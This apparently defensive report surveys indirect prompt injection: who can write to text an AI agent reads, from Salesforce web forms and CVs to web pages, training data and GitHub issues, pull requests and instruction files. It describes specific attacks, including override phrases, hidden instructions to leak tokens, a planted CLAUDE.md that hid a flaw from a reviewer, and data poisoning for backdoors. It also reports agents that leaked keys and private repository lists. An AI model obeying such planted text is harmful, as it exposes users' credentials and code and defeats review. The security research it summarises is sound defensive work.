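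Salesforce sells a system for managing customer records and a platform, Agentforce, for building AI agents that can use those records. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves each entry as a lead, a record of a possible customer. In 2025, the security company Noma found that a visitor could put instructions for an agent in the form, and named the flaw ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on.

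A visitor without an account could give instructions to a Salesforce AI agent by entering them in a form with enough room for the text. According to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*, these instructions could make the agent send out other people's email addresses, information about possible sales and historical records.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce allowed its agents to send data only to trusted web addresses, as Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* describes. It had also secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The flaw became public on 25 September. Noma showed that an attack was possible but did not show that one had occurred.

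Users were also advised to check their existing leads for unusual entries, because the fix didn't remove anything visitors had already written. A planted instruction could still be in a record, where an agent might read it.

Salesforce's fix, like Microsoft's removal of external links, limits where data can go. Visitors can still write to the form, which has to accept their input to be useful. Blocking outgoing data also doesn't stop an instruction that works entirely inside the system, such as one telling the agent to rate a lead highly.

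### Job applications

Job applicants want that kind of judgement, and CVs are the only channel discussed here with large-scale evidence of real outsiders trying to influence an automated system. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ. The researchers used software to find text that a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, and a language model to classify whether it was an attempt at manipulation. This method flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

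In more than 90% of the CVs with hidden text, that text consisted only of skills, experience, copied job requirements or similar material. The shares reported for the study's two sets of CVs imply that only about 140 contained instructions to a model, or roughly one in 1,400 of all the CVs studied. The often-repeated figure of 1% therefore covers hidden text of any kind, most of which isn't indirect prompt injection in the strict sense.

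The practice is also older than screening by language models. From 2019 to 2023, the software flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs in the longer-running set. Applicants were probably trying to influence keyword searches then. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. According to the paper's abstract, hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the rate was falling in both sets by the end of the data. In the set where the researchers could estimate the number of such CVs, that number still rose because more people were applying.

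Zhang and colleagues' claim that their 1% is a conservative lower bound is hard to accept. In the part of the data where they ran two detectors, the one behind the main figure flagged 793 CVs, and their manual checks suggest that about 683 were real cases. The other detector found 41 more, for a total of about 724, which is fewer than the first detector flagged. But they checked only 100 of the roughly 61,000 CVs that both detectors passed. They found no hidden text in those 100, but a sample that small could easily miss it if 2% of the CVs contained it. The true rate could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

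Software that looks for suspicious instructions would miss most of this manipulation. On a test set of 10,000 CVs, two general-purpose detectors found 7% and 5% of the manipulated ones. A third found 87%, but more than 99% of the CVs it flagged had not been manipulated. Detection is hard because a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other. The researchers' two detectors work better because they compare what a person can see with what the software extracts. hireEZ now uses both in its products.

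The study doesn't show whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, because the data didn't include hiring decisions. The researchers suggest that false qualifications may work more reliably than instructions, since many screening systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be dropped in that step. *ResumeShield* (2026) presents this as a finding of the study, but the study didn't test it. *ResumeShield* also cites controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many applicants used it.

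## Who can write to what an AI system reads on the web?

In the cases so far, outsiders sent their text to a particular company or person. On the web, an author can publish a page and wait for AI systems to find it, so the invented company's table lists the writers for web search as "Anyone". A team may try to narrow this group by letting its assistant read only approved domains, such as those of a large shop, a newspaper or Wikipedia.

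### Why a list of approved domains is not a list of writers

A domain has one registered owner, but its pages can carry text from many other people. A product page at a large online shop might have these writers:

| Part of the page | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Product description | The shop, or an outside seller if the site is a marketplace |
| Reviews and questions | Anyone with a customer account |
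| Advertisements | Advertisers, through an advertising network |
| Text added by a script from another company | The company that supplies the script |
| Metadata and HTTP headers (technical notes that browsers don't display) | The shop and the companies that run its website |

Approving a shop's domain lets in text from everyone who can write on its site, including customers who post reviews. Newspapers have comment sections, forums consist almost entirely of strangers' posts, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. As with a document and its comments, the reviews should have their own row in the list of writers only if the application keeps them separate from the rest of the page.

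Unrelated websites sometimes share a domain. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that it had found planted instructions on live sites. Two of those sites used a Cloudflare hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain of the same domain. A team that approved the parent domain would approve every customer's site.

A person who shares a link can also add to what an AI system reads. Unit 42 mentions a technique called HashJack, in which an attacker adds instructions to a legitimate web address after a # sign. Browsers don't send that part of the address to the website, so the site's owner can't see or remove the instructions. An assistant that receives the full address along with the page will read them, and the domain will still match the approved list.

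Domains also change owners. If a company lets its registration lapse, someone else can buy the name and gain its place on every list of approved domains that includes it. Salesforce had to secure an expired domain that was still on such a list when it fixed ForcedLeak.

Inspecting a site before approving it helps, but the employee who checks it might never see what the assistant will read. A site's operator could show planted instructions only to AI agents and give everyone else an ordinary page, as Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

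Domain lists are still useful because they exclude people who can publish only on their own sites. When staff write everything on a site, as with a tax authority's guidance pages, the list may come close to identifying the writers.

### Publishing a page and having it retrieved

Publishing a page takes minutes, but the page affects an assistant only if the assistant retrieves it. If a user provides the page's address, the assistant can open it directly. If the assistant runs a search, the page has to rank high enough for the assistant to open it, or at least to read its title and short extract in the results.

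Getting an AI system to repeat a planted claim is hard for a broad question that thousands of pages answer, but it can be very easy for a narrow one. In a test that the BBC reported in February 2026, its technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. The site gets little traffic, but within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim when asked about the subject, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, so his page had almost no competition.

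Germain also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, his host searched for them, and Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, described two of the made-up officers as real.

According to Germain, these pages worked by making false claims in ordinary articles, without needing to instruct the model. A filter that looks for planted instructions would probably have missed them, just as such filters missed most of the false qualifications hidden in CVs.

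Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that ranked her first in a later contest, in Paris, but the chatbot still named him as champion. He thinks the main reason was that the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, an article exposing the trick helped keep it working. But this is his guess about a single failed attempt, and neither reporter tested a question on which established sites compete.

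Businesses have reason to try the same thing, and Germain says he found companies influencing AI answers about health products and personal finance. He also cites an unnamed study that asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, its answers cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

Attackers can also push their sites up the search results so that AI agents are more likely to find them. The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that did this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both contained instructions that people couldn't see.

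Someone who writes on a page that already ranks well doesn't have to get a new page to rank. For example, a customer who reviews a popular product is writing on a shop page that is already near the top of the search results. An approved list of well-known sites excludes most publishers, but it may make an AI system more likely to retrieve what strangers post on those sites.

The record for a web channel should describe the kinds of questions the assistant searches the web to answer. For example, a coding assistant that looks up an obscure error message may find only one page that mentions it, and anyone could have written that page. A single retrieval may also have lasting effects if the assistant saves what it read to memory.

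### How often people plant instructions on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count so far of prompt injections on the web. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and searched for them in pages from 1.2 billion web addresses. These addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers.

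The searches produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar ones as a group and inspecting the rest individually. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without further checks, because the matched phrases have no normal use there. The review left 15,387 injections.

Only part of that total came from the 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, which contained 12,075 of the injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The other 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched specifically for servers with these phrases. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) compares its GitHub results with a web figure of about 13 per million pages, which appears to come from dividing the combined total by the number of Common Crawl addresses alone.

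Khodayari and colleagues also recorded who had written the Common Crawl injections:

| Writer | Injections | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors of content such as job listings | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users who posted comments and similar text | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators wrote 81% of the injections, but on 106 of the 285 sites (37%), the text came from someone other than the operator. The two counts differ because an operator can put one instruction on thousands of pages by changing a template, while users usually post one comment at a time. The site count is more useful for a team that approves whole sites, because even a carefully chosen site may carry text its operator didn't write.

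Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. But some categories, including job listings and shopping, had elevated rates even among the top 1,000, possibly because outsiders supply much of the text on those sites.

### What the planted instructions are for

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to disrupt, block or detect AI systems. Across all three data sources, the numbers were as follows, with some injections counted under more than one purpose:

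| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but they had to infer its purpose from the text. The most common wording in their data, found on 373 sites, instructs the model to return random numbers. A site operator who writes this may only want to keep away programs that copy the site.

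The instructions rarely worked in tests. The researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. Models followed the instructions much less often when given the page's full code, which shows that some text is hidden, but the longer input also caused failures. With the raw server response, which includes the headers, 26% of runs ended in an error. The models only wrote summaries, so the results don't show what an agent with tools would have done.

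The format in which the model receives a page also affects who counts as a writer. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the page's code. An application that gave the model only what a person sees on screen would leave most of these out. Ordinary text extraction removes the headers but keeps white or tiny text and discards the styling that would show the text was hidden.

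The count is a lower bound. Searching for known phrases misses unusual wording and instructions in other languages, and this search didn't examine images. Common Crawl also covers few pages behind a login. The finding that 99% of the injections directly told the model to replace its task partly reflects the search, since the researchers looked for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The search would probably have missed Germain's articles.

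Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and reported in 2026 that it had found pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that streamed endless text. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could represent very few pages.

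Some people who address AI systems aren't trying to mislead them. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to include useful context in summaries of their pages. Unit 42's report begins with an instruction to AI agents to treat its examples as educational.

Unit 42 reports more serious attempts. A page advertising military glasses, with a fake discount and fake comments, contained 24 injections meant to get it approved by an AI system that reviews advertisements. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using the technique as a weapon. This is true in that they are planting the instructions, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the advertisement reviewer succeeded. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was irrelevant output, such as the word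 "cabbage" repeated five million times.

The two datasets differ on how often the instructions are visible. Unit 42 found visible plain text in 37.8% of its cases, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible injections among their 15,387. The two studies used different samples and methods, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

### Moltbook and writers added by mistake

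A site's design may also be misleading about who can write to it. Moltbook, a forum that became popular in early 2026, was supposed to have AI agents posting and people only watching. It had more than 1.5 million registered accounts about two weeks after launch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Many belonged to assistants that could also use their owners' other accounts, so a post on the forum could reach a model with access to someone's private data.

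Moltbook was designed so that only registered agents could write to it directly, but anyone who looked at the code the site sent to every visitor's browser could do so too. That code contained a key to the site's database, and because of a configuration error, the key let anyone who had it read and change every table without logging in, as TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* explains. The security company Wiz found the key within minutes while browsing the site as a normal user.

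A stranger could therefore edit existing posts and add instructions for the agents that read them. The database also held 1.5 million access tokens, which a stranger could use to post as any agent, including the best-known ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. The name on a post was no evidence of who had written it, and a post could change after someone had checked it. Wiz showed that strangers could have written to the site, but did not show that any attacker had done so. Moltbook's team secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

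The design also failed to account for the people behind the agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that there were about 17,000 of them, and anyone who controls an agent can tell it what to post. An analyst could have added these people to the list of writers by asking who ran the accounts. Finding the strangers who could also write to the site would have required checking the permissions actually in force, for example by trying to change a post without logging in.

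### Training data

Web pages can also influence a model through its training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to exploit the timing of data collection. Some large datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the contents separately, so anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could change what later users received. The other method used Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edited an article just before it was copied could get false text into the copy, even if volunteers reverted the edit minutes later.

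An attacker may not need many documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, although the larger models had trained on far more text. The result may not extend to leading models, which are much larger, or to behaviour more harmful than the gibberish this backdoor produced.

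A team that uses another company's model usually can't find out who wrote the model's training data, so it can only record those writers as unknown. If the team trains a model on its own documents, it can list their writers as it would for any other channel.

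## Who can write to what coding agents read?

Open-source projects invite text from strangers because they depend on outside bug reports and fixes. On GitHub, AI agents now read much of this text. Some label new bug reports or look for duplicates, some review proposed changes, and some write code. The invented company's table had two rows for its public repository, one for code and one for issues, but a coding agent may read several other parts of the repository.

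### What a stranger can write in a public repository

Many of these other parts come with a *pull request*, a proposal to change the code. Someone without write access can make their own copy of the repository (a fork), change the copy and ask the project's maintainers to merge the change. The proposer chooses the request's title and description, the name of the branch that holds the change, and the message attached to each commit (a saved set of changes).

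| Part of the repository | Who can write it | Must a maintainer accept it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code, README and other files on the default branch | Committers, and anyone whose pull request they merge | Yes, if the writer is an outsider |
| Changed files in an open pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | No |
| Title and description of a pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | No |
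| Branch name and commit messages in a pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | No |
| Title and description of an issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | No |
| Comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | No |

A stranger needs a maintainer's approval to get text into the merged files, but not to open a pull request or an issue. An agent that reviews pull requests has to read each one before anyone decides whether to merge it, and an agent that sorts issues reads text that is never merged. Strict merge rules therefore protect the code but don't keep strangers' text from reaching these agents.

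In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that text of this kind could be enough to steal credentials. His attack, Comment and Control, used pull request titles, issue text and comments. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. According to a copy of his post on ThreatCluster, he attacked Google's agent by putting an instruction in an issue's title and following it with stronger ones. The agent then publicly posted its own API key, which gives access to a paid model account. GitHub had given Copilot three additional protections (environment filtering, secret scanning and network restrictions), but Guan reports that he got past all of them.

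### Instruction files in changes that nobody has accepted

Many coding agents look in the repository for an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to explain how the project works, and the agent treats them as instructions from whoever runs it. But when a workflow downloads a pull request for review, it usually gets the repository as it would look after the merge, including any instruction file the pull request adds or changes. A stranger can therefore give the reviewing agent instructions by putting them in a pull request.

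*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. In one test, a pull request added a module for protecting web forms that compared secret tokens in a way that could reveal them through small differences in timing. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to ignore such comparisons because a separate security team checked them. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but didn't mention it when the file was included.

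The researchers tried eleven kinds of attack on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the nine models they tested with instruction files, seven followed the malicious instructions in both attacks, one to steal a credential and one to distort a review. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. The models were much better at resisting similar instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, where six of the nine resisted every attempt to steal data or distort a review. In one comparison, three Gemini models refused in every run to reveal an API key when the request was in the pull request's description, but revealed it in every run when the request was in GEMINI.md.

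For that comparison, the researchers had to change Google's workflow. By default, GitHub doesn't give a project's secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from forks, so they switched to a trigger that does, an option Google documents with a security warning. Each result also comes from only five runs, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%. Guan did get a Gemini key through issue text, so the failures in these tests don't show that such attacks can't work.

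Two of the instruction-file attacks also worked outside GitHub, in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, in workflows that the researchers wrote themselves. On Hugging Face, the attempt to steal a token also worked when it was placed in the pull request's description.

Instruction files in open pull requests therefore need their own row in the list of writers, with the entry "anyone with a GitHub account". A team could narrow this to the writers of merged code by loading such files only from the default branch. Removing every .md file is a cruder fix, because it also removes ordinary documentation and leaves other formats in place, such as the files where Gemini's command-line tool looks for custom commands.

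A stranger can also waste a project's money without getting the model to break any rules. A maximum-length pull request description that asked for a very long response cost the repository's owner $1.11 in model charges when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused. Versions of this attack worked in all four workflows where the researchers tried it.

### Who can start the agent

Many of these agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out a project's automated tasks, called workflows, when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue. The workflow usually runs the model through a ready-made component called an action. Some actions can check who caused the event and refuse to run for people outside the project.

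This check on the invoker keeps strangers' text out only if the invoker also wrote what the agent reads. When an agent runs on each new issue, the person who opens the issue both invokes the agent and writes what it reads, so a rule that admits only maintainers excludes strangers' text. But if a maintainer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the check passes and the agent reads the stranger's report. If an agent goes through the open issues on a timer, no person invokes it, so the check has no one to apply to.

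*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 actions, nearly all from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace. Only 21 had explicit controls on who could start them. This makes the controls seem rarer than they are in practice, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model and most of the rest have few users. Anthropic's claude-code-action, by far the most popular action, and OpenAI's codex-action both have such controls. Together they account for roughly three quarters of the uses of the ten most popular actions in the study.

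A project can turn off the control that limits who can start its agent. OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, had a workflow that used Codex to choose labels for each new issue. The workflow's list of allowed users contained only an asterisk, which stands for everyone. This was probably deliberate, since a labelling agent that ignored strangers would be of little use to a public project. But it let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent and write what it read.

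Isbarov and colleagues found the same combination in a workflow for Cline, another coding agent. Any comment containing "@cline" started the workflow, no matter who wrote it. The researchers opened an issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request, and in all five runs the agent published a list of the owner's private repositories. This test used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. The attack failed in the two other workflows where they tried it, which used newer models.

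Limiting automated review to trusted authors was the most effective single defence in their tests. It stopped all nine attacks that arrived by pull request, though one of five ordinary review tasks also failed. However, it denies outsiders automated review and does not protect against an instruction file that someone has already merged.

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each workflow run for an outside contribution. Once the maintainer approves, the agent still reads the whole contribution. The maintainer is an approver only for the text they examine, and they may approve the run because they want the agent to examine the contribution for them.

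Sometimes the platform excludes a writer for reasons that the permissions don't show. Isbarov and colleagues tested an agent that repairs failing code after reading the error log. They added a test whose error message contained an instruction to move the label for a published version onto new, unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs when they submitted the test from the repository owner's account. When they submitted it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub didn't provide information that the workflow required. So only people with permission to push code could write to the log, not everyone who could open a pull request. A team can find such limits by testing with an account unconnected to the project.

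### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

Other programs often use a model's answer as input. In the Codex workflow, one job sent the issue's title and description to the model, which returned a list of labels. A second job then applied the labels. A stranger who opened an issue could therefore influence a command in the second job without writing any part of that command.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called TaintAWI to find such routes automatically. It uses *taint analysis*, a technique that marks data from untrusted sources and follows the marks through a program. The tool needs a specification with three parts, written T = ⟨Src, Snk, San⟩:

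| Part | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Src (sources) | Fields that an outsider can fill | Titles and descriptions, comments, reviews, branch names, commit messages |
| Snk (sinks) | Places where an outsider's influence could do harm | An agent's prompt, or a later command that edits an issue or pushes code |
| San (guards) | Checks that stop an outsider from starting the agent | A list of allowed users, or a condition on the sender's role in the project |

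The sources are nearly a list of the channels a stranger can write to. The guards don't include prompt sentences that tell the model to ignore planted instructions, because the model reads these sentences along with the attack and may not obey them.

The tool draws each workflow as a graph and applies five rules. Here τ(u) = ⊤ means that item u is tainted, u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v, and A is one use of an AI action:

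1. Every source is tainted. If u ∈ Src, then τ(u) = ⊤.
2. Taint moves with the data. If τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v, then τ(v) = ⊤.
3. If tainted text reaches the prompt of an action that can use tools, the tool records a "prompt-to-agent" route.
4. If tainted text reaches any model's prompt, the model's output is tainted. If τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A), then τ(v) = ⊤.
5. If tainted output reaches a sensitive command, the tool records a "prompt-to-script" route. This happens when τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w ∈ Snk.

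It then discards any route that a guard closes to outsiders.

The rule about model output separates this from ordinary taint analysis, which follows data as a program copies it. A model may copy nothing from an issue and still give a different answer because of it. The rule therefore assumes that a stranger who contributed to the prompt always influences the answer. This exaggerates the stranger's power, but it is better for a list of writers to include too many people than too few. Without the rule, the tool would have found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers confirmed.

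The researchers ran the tool on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It found that outsiders' text could reach a sink in 881 workflows. Guards protected 362 of these, and the tool reported the other 519 as vulnerable. The researchers reviewed those 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported before.

"Exploitable" here means an outsider can start the workflow and their text can reach something sensitive. The figure is strong evidence of how many workflows are unprotected against outside writers, but it doesn't show how often a model would follow a planted instruction, because the researchers didn't attack the 496 workflows.

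The study groups its results by the field that carried the text rather than by the event that started the workflow. Some cases involved more than one field:

| Field | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Title or description of an issue | 429 |
| Title or description of a pull request | 50 |
| Comment or review | 24 |
| Branch name or commit information | 18 |

Of these 496 workflows, 393 called the model through actions/ai-inference, a simple component that takes a prompt and returns text and isn't an agent in the usual sense. The danger came from what the workflow did with that text. A team that listed writers only for its agents would have missed most of the cases in this study.

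Of the 519 reports, 93 came from projects that still had copies of an old version of a GitHub template. The template used a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary into a command between single quotation marks. If the summary itself contained a single quotation mark, the computer could treat the words after it as a new command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026.

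Checks on a model's output can leave out an important field. An example workflow from Google used Gemini to suggest labels for a batch of issues. The workflow checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue numbers came from the batch, so an instruction in one issue could change the labels on another. A flaw like this could defeat the common safeguard of having an agent act on an issue only after a maintainer has labelled it. If another agent can also set the label, strangers may be able to get it applied.

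Maintainers who replied mostly agreed with the researchers. Of the 343 new cases, the researchers prioritized 187 in projects that seemed to be in use. They found no private way to report 102 of these, and asked the maintainers to provide one. They reported the other 85 and received 26 replies. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the cases, accepted three and acknowledged two. The two acknowledged cases were the Codex workflow and Google's example, which Google has since changed. The low number of replies may depend more on how many projects have someone handling security reports than on whether the findings were right.

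The 496 cases are probably an undercount. The researchers checked 400 of the thousands of alerts that other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. Some of the 362 guarded workflows may also read strangers' text when a maintainer starts them.

Wang and colleagues also suggest putting only an issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions and may help the model distinguish the two. But the model still reads the issue, so the writer population stays the same, even though a tool that traces text into prompts might no longer report a problem.

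### Who has planted hidden instructions on GitHub

Knowing who can write to an agent doesn't show how many people try to manipulate it. Nakibly and Babo looked for attempts in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, plus a sample of older items and comments from a public archive.

They searched for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent may read in an item's raw text. Searching for phrases typical of prompt injection, as Khodayari and colleagues did on the web, works badly on GitHub because so many people there discuss the subject. In a trial on one month of data, 116 of the 123 matches that remained after filtering were false alarms.

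About 4.9 million items had hidden text of some kind, most of it harmless notes and markers for software. Two rounds of classification by language models, a check for templates and a manual review left 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI system. That is about 16 per million items searched, the same order of magnitude as the rate on the web.

| Purpose | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note that one agent has claimed a task |
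| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request to write reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | An order not to edit the section meant for humans |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An order to send the agent's access token to a stranger |

In July 2026, someone opened an issue that looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. In hidden text meant for the agent that looks for duplicate issues, they claimed the agent was in a "maintenance verification mode" and instructed it to copy its access token, in encoded form, into a variable with a harmless name. A later step might then have published the token from that variable.

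Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight to falsify the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. One account made 11 of the attacks by posting the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on the issue to give all of the account's repositories a star, GitHub's form of endorsement.

The attackers seem to have chosen their targets with some care. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 targeted a particular agent that the project ran. Nine used the real names of that agent's tools or outputs. The attackers could have learned these names from the agent's workflow file, which anyone can read in a public repository.

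Owners' accounts posted 13 of the attacks, including the 11 copies of the same issue. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no connection to the project, and the last came from an account that no longer exists. Among the 35 attacks from accounts that still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old, so ignoring new accounts would have stopped very few attacks. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

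Planted text also tends to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but that doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues could still read it.

The total of 43 covers only hidden text. It excludes attacks in visible titles, like the one Guan used against Gemini, and anything in commit messages, code or agents' instruction files. The archive also held only a small fraction of GitHub's comments, so the absence of comments among the 43 attacks is weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

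Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five recent models, using mock tools that recorded each model's actions without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed them at least in part in eight attacks (19%). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort issues. Projects are likely to choose a small, cheap model for this job because it runs on every new issue.

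The result is encouraging for the stronger models, but each was tested only once on each attack, and an attacker can open many issues. Opus's resistance also included giving no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so it didn't do the legitimate task in those cases either. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any of the attacks.

### When the account on an item didn't write its text

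Nakibly and Babo's classifiers initially flagged 13,141 items as containing hidden text meant for AI. In 7,890 of these (60%), all of that text came from the project's own templates. A template is a form that maintainers write for new issues or pull requests, often with hidden notes to the person filling it in. GitHub copies the whole form into each new item, so a note telling AI agents to identify themselves appears in hundreds of pull requests and looks as if hundreds of contributors wrote it.

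To find these cases, the researchers downloaded every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text. They counted a match if the texts were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, if one contained the other and was no more than twice as long, or if they shared at least 85% of their distinct words. They did not discard text just because it was repeated, since an attacker might also post the same instruction many times. The check still missed 50 items with template text from outside contributors, which the researchers identified only by hand.

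A pull request description can have two writers, because the contributor's account posts it but maintainers wrote the template text in it. An agent that ignored everything from outsiders' accounts would also ignore the maintainers' notes. But if it trusted all text resembling the template, a contributor could manipulate it by editing the template's wording before submitting the pull request.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A small game bot on Discord, a chat service, turned users' feature requests into GitHub issues, and the bot's owner had a coding agent build the features. One user requested a new command and added that it should also award them a million points, and that this part should be kept secret during review. A player had written this instruction, although the project's own bot posted the issue.

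### Coordination markers that anyone can copy

Two thirds of the hidden text for AI that Nakibly and Babo found consisted of messages that projects left for their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden comment with its name and the time. It waits eight seconds and reads the comments again, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Other projects use hidden notes to assign work or record the result of a review. This practice rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 per million in September.

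Almost all of these markers came from people or programs that belonged to the project, but far more people could write them. A marker is ordinary text in a public discussion, so anyone who can comment can read its format and post an identical one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a decision to skip a check. A forged marker of this kind could be more useful to an attacker than an instruction, because it needn't look suspicious and may go to a simple script that can't exercise judgement.

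A forged marker would work only if the agent or script doesn't check which account posted it. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine the projects' code for such checks, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project actually used. The closest case was in a Microsoft repository, where an attacker invented a note saying that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent must let it through.

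Removing all hidden comments, as GitHub does before its Copilot cloud agent reads an issue, would stop hidden forgeries but also break the projects' own markers. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only outsiders' hidden comments and accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts, a check the game bot would have passed.

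## How can someone write to a channel without having access to it?

The Discord player who asked for a million points didn't need a GitHub account to write to the project's issues, because a bot copied the request there. The player was an *indirect writer*, someone whose text reaches a channel because a program, a person or the AI system carries it there from another channel. Someone checking the channel's permissions would find the bot but not the player.

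To find indirect writers, the analyst checks what each program among the channel's direct writers reads. A helpdesk's service account, for example, passes on text from everyone who emails support, even though it looks like a single trusted writer. If other programs write to the source a program reads, the analyst checks what those programs read too, and continues until there is nothing left to trace.
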